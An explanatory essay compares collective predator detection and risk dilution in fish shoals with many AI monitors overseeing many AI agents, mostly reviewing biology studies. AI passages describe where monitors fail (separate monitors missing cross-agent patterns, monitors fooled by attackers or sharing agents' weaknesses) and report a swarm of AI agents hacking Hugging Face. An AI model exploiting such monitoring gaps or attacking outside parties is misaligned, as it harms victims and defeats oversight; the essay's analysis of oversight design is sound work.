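# Collective detection and risk dilution in fish shoals, compared with many AI monitors watching many agents

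## How is a fish shoal like a set of AI monitors?

A shoal is a group of fish that stay together, and a school is a shoal that swims in a coordinated direction. About a quarter of fish species shoal all their lives, and about half shoal for part of their lives. Shoaling helps fish feed and find mates, and it protects them from predators. A larger group has a better chance of noticing a predator because more animals are watching, which biologists call the many-eyes effect. Each fish's risk is also lower in a larger group when the predator can take only a few of them, which is the dilution effect.

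An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A monitor is a model, program or person that checks what an agent does and can raise an alert. Some companies now run hundreds of agents and use other AI models as monitors, because people cannot keep up. This arrangement resembles a shoal because it has many watchers and many possible victims, but it may not be safe for the same reasons. Collective detection and risk dilution both depend on conditions that a shoal can meet and a set of AI systems may not.

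### A river in Tabasco and a help desk

Near the city of Teapa in southern Mexico, sulphur springs feed streams that hold almost no dissolved oxygen. Sulphur mollies, small fish adapted to this water, spend most of their time just under the surface, sometimes thousands to the square metre. Their only known predators there are birds, which attack hundreds of times a day. For *Collective escape waves provide a generic defence against different avian predators*, Bierbach, Lukas and colleagues (2025) filmed two species of kingfisher, a heron and an egret hunting the fish. When a bird strikes, the fish dive in quick succession, their tails break the surface, and a visible wave runs across the shoal. The fish resurface three or four seconds later and often dive again.

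The more waves the fish made, the longer the birds waited before attacking, but birds that did attack caught fish just as often. The fish's response also depended on the kind of bird. Herons and egrets set off repeated waves on arrival more than 80% of the time. Green kingfishers, which perch quietly above the water, did so 36% of the time, and Amazon kingfishers never did. The fish either overlooked the kingfishers or saw them as less of a threat, and in both cases the shoal had little warning before the first strike, despite its thousands of eyes.

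In *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*, Koetsier (2026) interviews Steve Ancheta, the founder of Zig.ai, about running hundreds of agents at once. Agents work too fast for people to follow, and Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a growing market in AI models that watch other AI models and can block them. The same article warns that attackers can fool the monitoring models too, so ordinary security tools remain necessary.

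*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) works through a case in which a company runs several kinds of customer-support agents, each sending its records to a separate monitoring system. In the first week, the general-support agents settle 84% of requests themselves, pass 13% to technical support and 3% to billing, and the monitoring team reports normal operations. Yet a single customer's problem can go from general support to technical support, then to account management, back to technical support and back to account management. Each agent may be behaving normally by its own standards, and the pattern is visible only when all the agents are viewed together, which none of the separate monitoring systems does.

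### Hits, false alarms and the rarity of threats

These monitoring systems do anomaly detection, which means finding behaviour that departs from what is normal or allowed. *Agent System Operations* (2026) places anomaly detection between collecting records of what agents do and tracing a fault to its cause. Detection is meant to identify the agent and the step that look wrong.

Two rates describe how well any watcher does this. The detection rate is the share of real threats that it reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it reports as threats. The sulphur mollies can make both kinds of error with the great kiskadee, another of their predators, because it only dips its beak into the water when it attacks, which looks much like a harmless flyby. *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (Kilpatrick, 2026) analyses field records of these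 encounters. The shoals responded with repeated waves to 127 of 177 attacks, a detection rate of 72%, and to 26 of 81 flybys, a false alarm rate of 32%. Both rates are for a whole shoal and don't directly measure how well one fish tells attacks from flybys.

*LumiMAS* (2025) tested an anomaly detector for systems of several AI agents and found an average detection rate of 77% and an average false alarm rate of 27%. These rates resemble those of the fish only by coincidence. Detecting a kiskadee's beak is a very different task from detecting a faulty agent, and the rates don't show which was harder.

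How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of events a watcher sees that are real threats. In the *LumiMAS* results, about 75% of the detector's alarms were correct, which fits with its other two rates only if roughly half of the test cases contained a real problem. If only one case in a thousand contained a real problem, the same detector would raise around 350 false alarms for every true one.

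Base rates are hard to measure. Lukas, Romanczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic and visual stimuli combined promote stronger responses to aerial predation*, counted bird attacks and harmless overflights along fifty metres of stream, in half-hour surveys on four days. They left out birds that changed perch or walked along the bank because they could not count these reliably, although such movements probably disturb the fish a lot. Anyone measuring a base rate for AI agents must also decide what to count as an event. Harmful acts can look common as a share of finished tasks but very rare as a share of single commands.

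### Who plays which part

In a shoal, each molly watches for birds, is their prey, and dives when a warning reaches it. With AI agents, different parties fill these roles, and there is also an operator, the company or person that runs the agents.

| Part | In a shoal | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | The fish | The monitors |
| What they watch | The surroundings | The agents' actions |
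| Who bears the loss | The fish | The operator, and sometimes outsiders |
| Who acts on an alarm | The fish | The operator, or software that blocks the agent |
| Where the threat comes from | A predator outside the shoal | An outside attacker, or an agent itself |

The bottom row is the largest departure from the biology, because an agent can turn out to be the threat, whereas a molly never turns out to be a kiskadee. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents had left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and a message board that came to 1.2 million file fragments. METR had AI do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and still had doubts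 about whether the AI's account of the other agents was true.

The victim in that case was a company that was not running the agents, so the operator's losses don't measure all of the harm. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) also emphasizes how well AI agents share information with one another. Sharing information makes a shoal hard to surprise, but in this case the threat had that advantage.

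Separating the roles also changes the incentives. A fish or bird that watches for predators loses feeding time, but the whole group benefits, so each animal has a reason to leave the work to others. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Eyes and Sentinels in Selfish and Cooperative Groups*, treat this as a social dilemma. AI monitors don't have this conflict because they don't need to feed, and the operator, who pays for all of them, can order more watching. But monitors also lose nothing when they miss a theft, unlike a fish, which may die if it misses a heron. Poor monitors therefore stay in service until somebody tests them.

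Separating monitors from the agents they watch is a design choice, and some engineers have agents monitor each other instead. The software agents in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) watch their own teammates, because each agent can do its job properly only if the others do theirs. This is closer to a shoal, since the watcher has something at stake. But the failures in that paper were breakdowns in teamwork, often caused by something like a bad sensor, which a teammate would not be trying to hide.

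### Two literatures

No published study appears to have tested the fish shoal comparison on AI monitors. The comparison draws on two separate literatures, one on how animals avoid predators and one on how detectors and AI models make mistakes. Each of the works that come closest to linking them leaves a different part of the comparison unaddressed.

Pilgrim and colleagues use a model to explain why some animal groups share the watching among all their members while others, such as meerkats, post a sentinel. Sharing is more efficient when a little watching barely burdens an animal but constant watching burdens it heavily, as in an open field. A sentinel is more efficient when most of the burden comes from getting to a lookout post, because watching more from there adds little. The researchers speculate that the same logic may apply to technology, with cybersecurity as an example of many cheap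 sensors and space telescopes as an example of a few expensive ones.

*Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the many-eyes effect and dilution, but for simulated prey. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on large numbers of simple agents raises questions such as whether a swarm can protect against a predator. The paper *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) compares ant colonies with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Ants choosing a nest follow a quorum rule, under which the colony stops exploring and moves in once recruitment to one site passes a threshold. The paper likens that moment to the forest's final prediction. But choosing a nest is a different problem from noticing an enemy, and mistakes have different consequences.

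The closest thing to a test is a simulation in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026). It used groups of five, ten and twenty agents, some of them compromised (taken over by an attacker). Each agent added its level of suspicion to a shared pool, much as some bacteria release a signalling chemical. Old signals faded, and the group raised an alarm when the pool passed a threshold. With 40% of the agents compromised, this rule detected the problem in 71% to 87% of time steps, and it gave no false alarms when every agent was clean. A rule that raised the alarm whenever any single agent was suspicious caught practically everything but gave false alarms in 5% to 18% of clean time steps. Majority voting gave no false alarms but detected almost nothing.

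These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The benchmark used no language models, and the program drew every agent's suspicion score at random from a bell curve. More seriously, the compromised agents produced the high scores, in effect reporting themselves, while the clean agents detected nothing. Majority voting was bound to fail because the agents with something to report were always a minority. In a shoal, by contrast, the bird does not report itself, and many fish may see it. Banu's simulation is a fair test of a rule for adding up signals, but it does not test whether a crowd of monitors would detect any.

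### What the benefits rest on

Without a direct test, we have to judge the comparison part by part. The standard many-eyes models have explicit assumptions. In Pilgrim and colleagues' version, each animal scans its surroundings at random moments, independently of the others. A predator succeeds only if it completes its approach while no animal is scanning, because any animal that sees it will warn the rest. Dilution depends on a different assumption, that there is a limit on what the attacker can do. These assumptions raise four questions about both fish and AI systems.

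- Do the watchers look at the same threat? Many mollies may have the same heron in view. At the help desk each monitoring system sees one agent, so adding agents and monitors in pairs never puts a second pair of eyes on anything.
- Do they err independently? A second watcher is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. Fish in a dense shoal block one another's view, and Kilpatrick estimates that the mollies respond as if only about 13.5 independent detectors were at work. Monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they check, too. For this reason *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) uses a monitor with no language model in it, a program of fixed rules that, for instance, gives a warning when a step silently discards 30% of the rows in a table.
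- Do they share their warnings? The models assume that a warning reaches everyone. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that in real groups the animal that sees the predator first often has the better chance of escape. An alert that stays inside one monitoring system protects even less.
- Can the attacker strike only a few targets? The zoologist Foster puts dilution in its simplest form: an animal in a group of *N* has a 1/*N* chance of being the one that the predator eats. He and John Treherne found a close match in insects that skate on the sea around the Galápagos, where young sardines peck at them from below and large groups drew attacks about as often as small ones. An attacker who has found a trick that works on one AI agent may be able to use it on every copy.

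In a simple example, ten watchers, which may be fish or AI models, each report 30% of real threats (the detection rate) and 1% of harmless events (the false alarm rate). These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular animal or product. Each watcher rarely raises a false alarm but misses most threats on its own, so good protection depends on having many watchers.

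## How much better do larger groups detect predators?

A watcher that notices 30% of threats misses the other 70%. If a second watcher is just as good and its misses are independent of the first one's, it will miss 70% of the threats the first one missed, so the pair misses 49% of all threats. Each additional such watcher multiplies the remaining misses by 0.7, so three watchers miss 34% and ten miss 2.8%.

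In general, if each of *N* watchers notices a threat with probability *p*, each one misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and they all miss it with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one watcher notices is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

The idea goes back to the biologist Ronald Pulliam, who modelled it in 1973. According to *The contingencies of group size and vigilance* (Ale and Brown, 2007), the animals in his model scan independently, and each scan benefits the whole group.

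False alarms follow the same formula. Each of the ten watchers in the running example reports 1% of harmless events, so all ten stay quiet in about 90.4% of harmless events and at least one raises a false alarm in the other 9.6%. The table shows how the detection and false alarm rates grow with group size if the group reacts whenever any member does.

| Watchers | Threats that at least one notices | Harmless events that at least one reports |
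|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 39.5% |

The second watcher raises the detection rate by 21 percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only 1.2. Each watcher also raises the false alarm rate by nearly one point, so from the eleventh on, each adds more to the false alarm rate than to the detection rate.

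If threats are rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones. When one event in a thousand is a real threat, a lone watcher raises about 33 false alarms for every true one, and a group of ten raises about 98. That may still be worthwhile for a small fish, because a needless dive takes only a few seconds and failing to notice a heron can be fatal.

### Scans, speed and shared warnings

In models where animals scan at random moments, an animal that looks up *v* times a second on average has probability e^(−vT) of not looking up during a predator's approach that lasts *T* seconds. Scanning rates add across a group, so a group whose rates sum to *S* notices the predator with probability 1 − e^(−ST).

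Pilgrim and colleagues show that this is Pulliam's formula in another form. A watcher that notices a threat with probability *p* has a vigilance of −ln(1 − p), which is 0.357 when *p* is 30%. Ten such watchers have a combined vigilance of 3.57 and miss e^(−3.57), or 2.8%, of threats, the same as before. Detection only about triples when vigilance grows tenfold, because detection cannot exceed 100%. Pilgrim and colleagues base their whole analysis on this limit. Watching can at most remove the threat entirely, so additional watching must eventually add less and less benefit.

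The scanning version also predicts that larger groups will detect predators sooner, which would give prey more time to escape. If one animal looks up every ten seconds on average, some member of a group of ten looks up about once a second, so the average wait for the first scan is a tenth as long.

Ale and Brown relax the assumption that a warning protects every animal fully. Their model weights an animal's own watching separately from its companions' watching. If the companions' weight is zero, an animal gains nothing from their watching, however many there are. *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing* reports that field studies often fail to find the independent scanning that both versions need.

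### Looking up less often

By the formula, ten animals can match a lone watcher's 30% chance of noticing a threat even if each would notice only 3.5% of threats by itself, so each animal in a group can watch much less. How often each animal raises its head to scan is the easiest thing to measure in the field, and many studies have found that animals in larger groups scan less often. Other studies found no effect or the opposite one, and elk and bison in Yellowstone National Park did not scan less often in larger groups.

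Even where scanning falls with group size, the decline is poor evidence that larger groups detect predators better. In Ale and Brown's model, dilution alone makes each animal safer, so an animal in a large group has less reason to look up even if no other animal warns it of danger. Ale and Brown also cite a 1995 paper by Lima that found no support for collective detection. To find out whether larger groups detect predators better, researchers have to present groups of different sizes with a predator, or something like one, and see which groups notice.

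*Flocking as an antipredator strategy in doves* (1975) was an early test of this kind. It examined how wild laughing doves, feeding in flocks of different sizes, first detected an aerial predator and escaped. Larger flocks were more likely to detect the predator, but only within certain limits, and intermediate-sized flocks best balanced watching and feeding. Work on fish followed in the 1980s.

### Mosquitofish in a Y-shaped channel

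In 2011 Ward, Herbert-Read, Krause and colleagues published a laboratory experiment on mosquitofish, a small freshwater species. The fish swam along a channel that split into two arms, one of which held a replica predator. They swam alone, in pairs, or in groups of four, eight or sixteen.

Lone fish chose the safe arm about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Groups of eight or more chose it almost 90% of the time, according to the University of Sydney's account, *Larger groups make better decisions*. Even pairs were more accurate than lone fish. The larger groups also typically decided in less than half the time a lone fish took. Krause, of the Leibniz Institute of Freshwater Ecology and Inland Fisheries (IGB) in Berlin, said the speed surprised the team because people often assume that communication takes time.

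We can roughly compare these results with the simple formula by assuming that a fish either spots the replica and avoids it, or misses it and picks an arm at random. A lone fish's score of 56% then means that it spots the replica about 12% of the time. If each fish in a group has an independent chance of spotting the replica, and the group follows any fish that does, the formula predicts 61% accuracy for pairs, 70% for groups of four, 82% for eight and 94% for sixteen. The real groups of eight did somewhat better than predicted, and accuracy levelled off sooner as group size increased.

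That is a decent match, but it depends heavily on how well lone fish do. IGB's *Two decide faster and more clever than one* (2011) reports that they succeed around 50% of the time. If the rate were exactly 50%, lone fish would detect nothing, and a group would have no detections to pool.

Larger groups might also do better because they are more likely to contain an expert. Biologists call this the pool-of-competence effect. A group can benefit this way by following one skilled fish, without combining what each fish sees. To check for this effect, the team tested each fish alone nine times. The scores varied no more than chance would produce, so the team found no sign of experts.

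Ioannou (2016), in *Swarm intelligence in fish*, doubts that this rules out experts, since a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Nine trials are very few. An expert that chose correctly three times in four would average just under seven safe choices, and an ordinary fish with a 56% chance per trial would make seven or more about one time in six by luck. Ioannou adds that many shoaling fish find isolation stressful, so a fish's score when tested alone may be a poor guide to how it performs in a group. Different fish could also be the experts on different days, since hunger or motivation can change which fish does best.

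Experts seem to matter in some other tasks. Ioannou describes an experiment in which guppies had to tell apart two shoals, or two patterns of dots, that differed in number. Pairs of guppies did better than single fish, but only about as well as the better member of the pair would have done alone. Pairs of zebrafish choosing between colours gave a similar result. If these pairs had pooled two independent judgements, they should have beaten their better member.

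Ward and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that the fish divided the watching among themselves. Each fish changed direction less often in a larger group, which they took as a sign that it was scanning a smaller part of its surroundings and leaving the rest to others. This evidence is indirect, because fish in a group also align with their neighbours, which might make them turn less even if they weren't dividing up the watching.

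A computer model that Bottinelli and colleagues published in 2013 provides better support. Their simulated fish followed ordinary shoaling rules in the same Y-shaped channel, and reproduced both the greater accuracy of larger groups and the way the real fish moved. Ioannou considers this good support for the idea that the improvement comes from many small interactions between fish. He also thinks it unlikely that the fish did better just because company made them feel safer, since that should have made larger groups less careful to avoid the predator.

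Every trial in the experiment had a predator in one of the arms, so the results don't show how often groups of different sizes would flee when no predator was present. This false alarm rate matters a great deal for the many-eyes effect. Groups could not score well by shying away from everything, though, because they had to pick an arm.

### Attacks and flybys on the El Azufre

Pacher, Krause and colleagues (2025) filled that gap by studying sulphur mollies in the El Azufre river in Tabasco. Their paper in *Science Advances* compares how shoals of different sizes reacted to more than two hundred events, which were either attacks by great kiskadees or harmless flybys.

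In the field, Pacher and colleagues judged what a shoal had decided by what it did after its first dive. If the shoal kept diving in repeated waves, sometimes for several minutes, they counted that as a decision that the threat was real. If it stopped, they counted the disturbance as one the shoal had treated as harmless. They could not use the first dive itself because mollies seem to dive first and adjust to the danger afterwards. *Acoustic and visual stimuli combined promote stronger responses to aerial predation* reports that when mollies in a laboratory were exposed to artificial sights and sounds, more than 96% started to dive whatever the stimulus was. They dived deeper, faster and for longer when sight and sound came together, as happens when a bird hits the water.

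By this measure, larger shoals detected more of the attacks. Neumann, in *Better together*, the IGB's account of the study, reports that the largest shoals detected nearly 100% of them. The response to harmless flybys did not change with shoal size. Larger shoals were also quicker to decide to keep diving after the first sign of a disturbance. The improvement continued in shoals of tens of thousands of fish, according to the preprint, *Better and faster collective decisions by larger fish shoals in the wild*.

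The simple formula cannot produce this pattern. If any one fish could set off the whole shoal, larger shoals would have more false alarms. Suppose each fish mistook one flyby in ten thousand for an attack. In a shoal of ten thousand, at least one fish would make that mistake on about 63% of flybys, and in a shoal of a hundred thousand, on practically all of them. The formula also leaves almost no room for detection to improve in shoals this large, because twenty fish as good as the watchers in the running example would already catch 99.9% of attacks. There would be more room only if each fish had a tiny chance of noticing an attack, and each fish's false alarms would then have to be even rarer.

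So the shoal must be combining information in a way that separates attacks from flybys, instead of just reacting to the first fish that panics. A group can do this with a quorum rule, but Neumann reports that the researchers find such rules hard to apply to shoals of tens or hundreds of thousands, where no fish can keep track of all the others. They suspect instead that the shoal is near criticality, a state in which a large system passes on information especially well. Pacher compares the shoals to neural networks. The criticality explanation is still a conjecture, and the abstract in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Fast & Fin-telligent!* leaves the mechanism to future studies.

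An experiment on another species shows that a group can be accurate without any one fish spotting the answer. Berdahl and colleagues (2013), whose study Ioannou describes, projected moving dark patches onto the floor of a tank of golden shiners, small fish that prefer the dark. Larger groups tracked the patches better, and 256 fish still did better than 128. The groups followed the patches because the fish slowed down wherever it was dark and swam towards places where others had bunched together. They did not speed up towards the dark areas. The mollies decide much faster than the shiners, so their mechanism may be quite different.

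The field result also calls for caution. The researchers concluded that false alarms stayed constant because they found no trend in them, which is the same sort of negative evidence that Ioannou criticizes in the mosquitofish study. The flybys were only some of the two-hundred-odd events, and a modest rise in false alarms could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

Nobody assigned the wild fish to large or small shoals, either, so the shoals may have differed in other ways. *The shoal remembers*, a later work on the same fish from Science of Intelligence, the Berlin research cluster behind both studies, reports that mollies responded with stronger waves when a second attack came close to the site of an earlier one, and that the waves in turn influence the birds' decisions, such as where to attack next. If large shoals draw more attacks, that alone might make their fish readier for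 the next one. But it would more likely make them jumpier in general than better at telling a kiskadee's attack from its flyby.

### Neighbours in the way

The formula gives every watcher the same chance of noticing a threat, regardless of group size. In a real shoal, fish block one another's view, and Davidson, Sosna and colleagues (2021) measured how much in *Collective detection based on visual information in animal groups*.

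Researchers filmed groups of 10, 30, 70 and 151 young golden shiners, each about five centimetres long, in a shallow tank measuring 2.1 by 1.2 metres. Software tracked the position and posture of every fish, and the researchers drew lines from each fish's eyes to 200 points on a ring around the group. If no neighbour's body crossed a line, they counted the fish as able to see out in that direction. They also allowed for the 25-degree blind spot behind a shiner. Because the fish swam at slightly different depths, the researchers assumed that a random quarter of the neighbours did not block a fish's view.

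In the groups of ten, nearly every fish could see out of the group in nearly every direction. As the groups grew, the average fish saw less, and the differences between fish widened. Somewhere between 30 and 70 fish, these differences became large enough that some fish might detect an object that others could not. How much a fish could see depended mostly on its position at the time. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for only about 8% of the variation, because the fish kept changing places.

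The shape of a fish also affects how many members can see out of the group. When a group swims in one direction, a single neighbour alongside can block a fish's whole view to that side, whereas the view ahead depends on several fish. More members could therefore see out to the front than to the sides, and the fewest could see out behind.

To explain these results, Davidson and colleagues built a highly simplified model in which the group is a disc of randomly scattered fish that can block one another's view of the edge. Each bit of distance adds the same small risk of a blockage, so the chance of a clear view falls exponentially with distance. For a fish looking towards the edge from a distance *g*, the chance is e^(−λg), where λ measures how strongly the crowd blocks the view.

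The researchers set the disc's radius to 1 and let λ grow with group size N, using λ = λ₀N^q. The best fit to the real fish was λ₀ = 0.129 and q = 0.58. An exponent of 0.5 would roughly describe groups that keep the same density as they grow. The fitted exponent is slightly higher, and the larger groups did pack slightly more tightly. With these values, the model gives approximately the following averages.

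| Fish in the group | Share of directions in which each fish can see out | Fish that can see out in any one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 7 |
| 30 | 51% | 15 |
| 70 | 37% | 26 |
| 151 | 26% | 39 |

The largest group has fifteen times as many fish as the smallest, but less than six times as many can see out in a given direction. In larger groups, more fish can see any one threat, but their number grows more slowly than the group does.

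Blocked views reduce detection most when predators are well hidden, which is also when a group most needs extra watchers. If 39 fish in a group of 151 have clear views and each notices 30% of threats, the group misses almost none, so the blocked views of the other 112 make no practical difference. If each notices only 2%, the group detects only a little over half of threats, compared with about 95% if all 151 had clear views.

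A fish with a clear line of sight to a predator may still fail to notice it, and there was no predator in the tank. The largest group had only one trial, while each of the others had three. In murky water every fish would see less, and fish on one side of a large shoal might not see a predator on the other side even with nothing in the way. Davidson and colleagues point out that large numbers can help in these conditions, because it is more likely that some fish will be close enough to see the predator.

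They also calculated views only in the horizontal plane, which suits a predator that swims up from the side. The sulphur mollies' predators attack from the air. A molly just under the surface may have a clear view upwards even with neighbours all around it, so the shiners' figures do not apply directly to the shoals on the El Azufre.

Fish could block less of each other's view by spreading out. Davidson and colleagues found that, among groups of the same size, more members could see outside the group when it covered a larger area. Whether the fish were swimming in one direction, circling or milling about made little difference.

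But a shoal that spreads out becomes worse at passing on an alarm. Earlier experiments had shown that a fish responds more to the share of its visible neighbours that have reacted than to their number. If a fish can see four others, one startled fish is a quarter of its neighbours, but if it can see twenty, one is only 5% and easier to ignore. In a tightly packed shoal, nearby bodies hide most of the others, so each fish sees few neighbours and a fright spreads easily.

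Shiners seem to shift this balance when they detect schreckstoff, a chemical that typically signals a nearby predator. They move closer together and become more responsive to threats, but they see less of what is outside the group. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these opposing effects may explain why the area a group covers does not predict how quickly it responds.

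## When does joining a group lower an animal's risk of attack?

Dilution works without any watching or warning. A fish that never notices a heron may still be safer in a shoal, because the heron may eat a different fish.

Suppose a heron attacks every group equally often, whatever its size, and takes one fish each time. If it attacks a lone fish, that fish dies. In a group of ten, each fish has a one in ten chance of dying under the 1/*N* rule, if the heron is equally likely to take any of them. The first few companions help most. Going from one fish to two cuts the risk per attack from 100% to 50%, but going from 100 to 101 cuts it only from 1% to 0.99%.

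Losses also add up over time. If the heron takes one fish every day and no new fish join, a group of ten loses half its members in five days, while a group of 100 loses 5%.

The heron eats one fish per attack however large the group is, so dilution only changes who bears the risk. When a tenth fish joins a group of nine, each of the nine sees its risk per attack fall from 11.1% to 10%. Those nine reductions add up to 10 percentage points, which is the risk the newcomer takes on. The newcomer is much better off than it was alone, when any attack would have killed it. But fewer fish die overall only if the heron attacks less often, for example because it now has one group to find instead of two.

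### Frogs round a pond

In the 1960s and 1970s, the biologists George Williams and Bill Hamilton used dilution to argue that animals might form groups for purely selfish reasons. Hamilton's 1971 paper, *Geometry for the Selfish Herd*, begins with frogs sitting around the rim of a circular pond. A snake will surface at an unknown point and eat the nearest frog.

A frog is in danger if it is the closest frog to where the snake comes up. Hamilton called the stretch of rim where this is true the frog's domain of danger, and it reaches halfway to the neighbour on each side. A frog with neighbours 20 and 40 centimetres away has a domain of 30 centimetres. If it hops into a 10-centimetre gap between two other frogs, its domain shrinks to 5 centimetres, wherever in the gap it lands. The domains of the two frogs it left grow by a total of 30 centimetres, and those of the two it joined shrink by a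 total of 5. The domains still cover the whole rim, so the snake still catches a frog. If every frog keeps hopping into smaller gaps, the frogs end up in clusters, although none is trying to help the others.

Foster thinks the most convincing evidence for this idea is an experiment with decoy seals. Alta De Vos and Justin O'Riain towed groups of four or five decoys behind a boat, varied the distances between them, and recorded which ones great white sharks attacked. A decoy's risk rose in proportion to its domain of danger.

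Real predators don't always take the nearest animal. *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk and survival* tracked pike hunting schools of golden shiners. The pike crept up on the fish and were often inside the school when they struck, so the fish just in front of the pike's head were in the most danger, not necessarily those on the outside. The pike also tended to approach the largest groups, which contradicts the assumption that groups of every size draw equal numbers of attacks.

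### Insects on the sea

Dilution is hard to measure because a larger group may also notice predators sooner, confuse them, or attract more of them. In *Evidence for the dilution effect in the selfish herd*, Foster and Treherne (1981) found a case without most of these complications, in which young sardines attack sea skaters in the Galápagos. The sea skaters are a few millimetres long and live in flotillas of one to over a hundred.

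The insects can't see the sardines coming up from below, so having more insects on the lookout doesn't help. They also can't fly or dive, and the ones the two zoologists observed were neither feeding nor mating. The zoologists watched flotillas of different sizes through binoculars for five minutes at a time and counted the attacks.

Attack rates were similar for flotillas of all sizes, so an insect in a flotilla of 100 was about 100 times less likely to be the target than an insect on its own. The decline in each insect's risk did not differ significantly from 1/*N*, where *N* is the flotilla's size.

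The match is impressive for a few hours' work over two afternoons, but it comes from one predator in one place. Foster later acknowledged that the observations dealt rather superficially with how easily predators find groups of different sizes.

Bats provide a second case, with much larger numbers. *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats* compares bats that fly in a dense column with bats that fly alone. There were more than 500 bats in the column for every lone bat, but about one in ten of 228 attacks was on a lone bat, so a lone bat's risk of attack was at least 50 times as high. Hawks were no less successful when they attacked the column than when they attacked lone bats, so the study found no evidence that the bats' watchfulness or the hawks' confusion explained the difference. The column could have protected its members by dilution or by keeping most of them away from the edge,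 and the study could not separate these two effects.

### Larger groups are easier to find

An animal benefits from joining a group only if the group does not attract too many extra attacks. The animal's risk is the rate at which predators find its group, multiplied by the chance that it is a victim when they do. Biologists call the combined effect attack abatement, after a 1986 model by Turner and Pitcher. If predators find a group of 100 a hundred times as often as a lone animal and take one victim each time, the higher rate of attack cancels out each member's lower chance of being the victim, so joining does not change the animal's risk.

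Turner and Pitcher considered two cases. In one, a nearby predator's chance of detecting a group doesn't depend on the group's size, and in the other, it rises in direct proportion to size. They expected most real cases to fall between these two, which leaves a very wide range. In *The effect of aggregation on visibility in open water*, Ruxton and Johnsen tried to narrow that range for fish in the open sea, where predators see their prey against a plain background of water.

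They modelled a tight, roughly spherical ball of fish viewed from the side. The greatest distance *r* at which a predator can see it satisfies

r·e^(cr) = 0.4 · C₀ · √N₀ · ∛(nV₀)

Here *n* is the number of fish and V₀ is the volume of water each one takes up, so the cube root reflects the width of the ball. C₀ is the contrast between the fish and the water, N₀ measures how much light the predator's eye collects, and *c* measures how quickly the water absorbs and scatters light.

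In perfectly clear water, *c* would be zero and the distance would grow in proportion to the width of the ball. A ball with 100 times as many fish is about 4.6 times as wide, so a predator could see it from 4.6 times as far away. In real water, contrast fades exponentially with distance, and the exponential term on the left cancels most of this gain. With *c* at 0.1 per metre, one of the values Ruxton and Johnsen used, a ball just visible at 20 metres would be visible at about 31 metres if it held 100 times as many fish.

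In every condition tested, a predator could see a group with 100 times as many fish from less than twice as far away. Even doubling the distance would expand the volume of water from which a predator could see the group by a factor of eight at most. If the predator finds the larger group eight times as often but still takes only one fish each time, each member has 8% of the risk it would have in the smaller group. This benefit is large, though much smaller than pure dilution would give.

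The table compares a member's risk in the larger group with its risk in a group a hundredth of the size.

| How often predators find the larger group | If they take one fish | If they take every fish |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | One-hundredth of the risk | The same risk |
| 8 times as often | 8% of the risk | 8 times the risk |
| 100 times as often | The same risk | 100 times the risk |

Ruxton and Johnsen probably overstate how visible large groups are, because they assume that the predator's eye combines all the light from the group perfectly. When they added a minimum contrast that the predator could detect, set at the lowest value measured in any animal, group size did not affect visibility in shallow water. But their model covers only sight and leaves out what happens after the predator arrives. A predator that stays and attacks the same group repeatedly can undo much of the dilution.

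Grouping can make prey harder to find, because a fixed number of animals forms fewer groups if the groups are larger. *Fitness trade-offs of group formation and movement by Thomson's gazelles* gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose a predator meets lone gazelles at a rate *aN* in a population of *N*. If groups of *G* are no easier to see than single animals, it meets groups at a rate of only *aN/G*. If it also kills one gazelle per meeting, total deaths fall by a factor of *G*. The gazelles benefit because the predator spends more time searching for each kill, so the benefit would shrink if the predator hunted longer to make up for lost meals.

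*Unified effects of aggregation reveal larger prey groups take longer to find* (2011) tested how clumping affects prey's risk of being found, using three-spined sticklebacks searching for midge larvae. Larger clumps were more conspicuous, but there were fewer of them, so they were further away on average. The greater distance outweighed the conspicuousness, and the fish had more trouble finding clumped prey.

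### A few eggs or the whole clutch

In *Predator hunting mode and host plant quality shape attack-abatement patterns*, Stephan, Low and colleagues (2016) tested attack abatement on the eggs of a beetle that lives on willows. Eggs can't watch for predators, confuse them or move to a safer position, so any benefit of being in a group must come from how often predators find the group and how many eggs they take.

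The bug *Anthocoris nemorum* eats some of the eggs in a clutch and moves on, while another bug, *Orthotylus marginalis*, stays until it has finished the clutch. The researchers put clutches of 5, 15 and 45 eggs on willow shoots, with the same total number of eggs in each size class, and left three bugs of one species in each cage for three days. They ran 79 trials.

With the bug that moves on, an egg was clearly safer in a larger clutch, although about a third of the possible benefit was lost because the bugs found larger clutches more easily. For example, if an egg in a clutch of 5 has a 45% chance of being eaten, full dilution would cut that to 5% in a clutch nine times as large, with 45 eggs. Losing a third of that 40-point improvement would leave the risk at about 18%. With the bug that finishes each clutch, an egg's risk hardly depended on clutch size.

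The benefit also depended on the bugs' other food. *Anthocoris nemorum* eats eggs but also drinks plant sap. On willows with better sap, it ate fewer eggs and large clutches gave more protection. The same prey in groups of the same size can therefore be safer where the predator has better alternative food.

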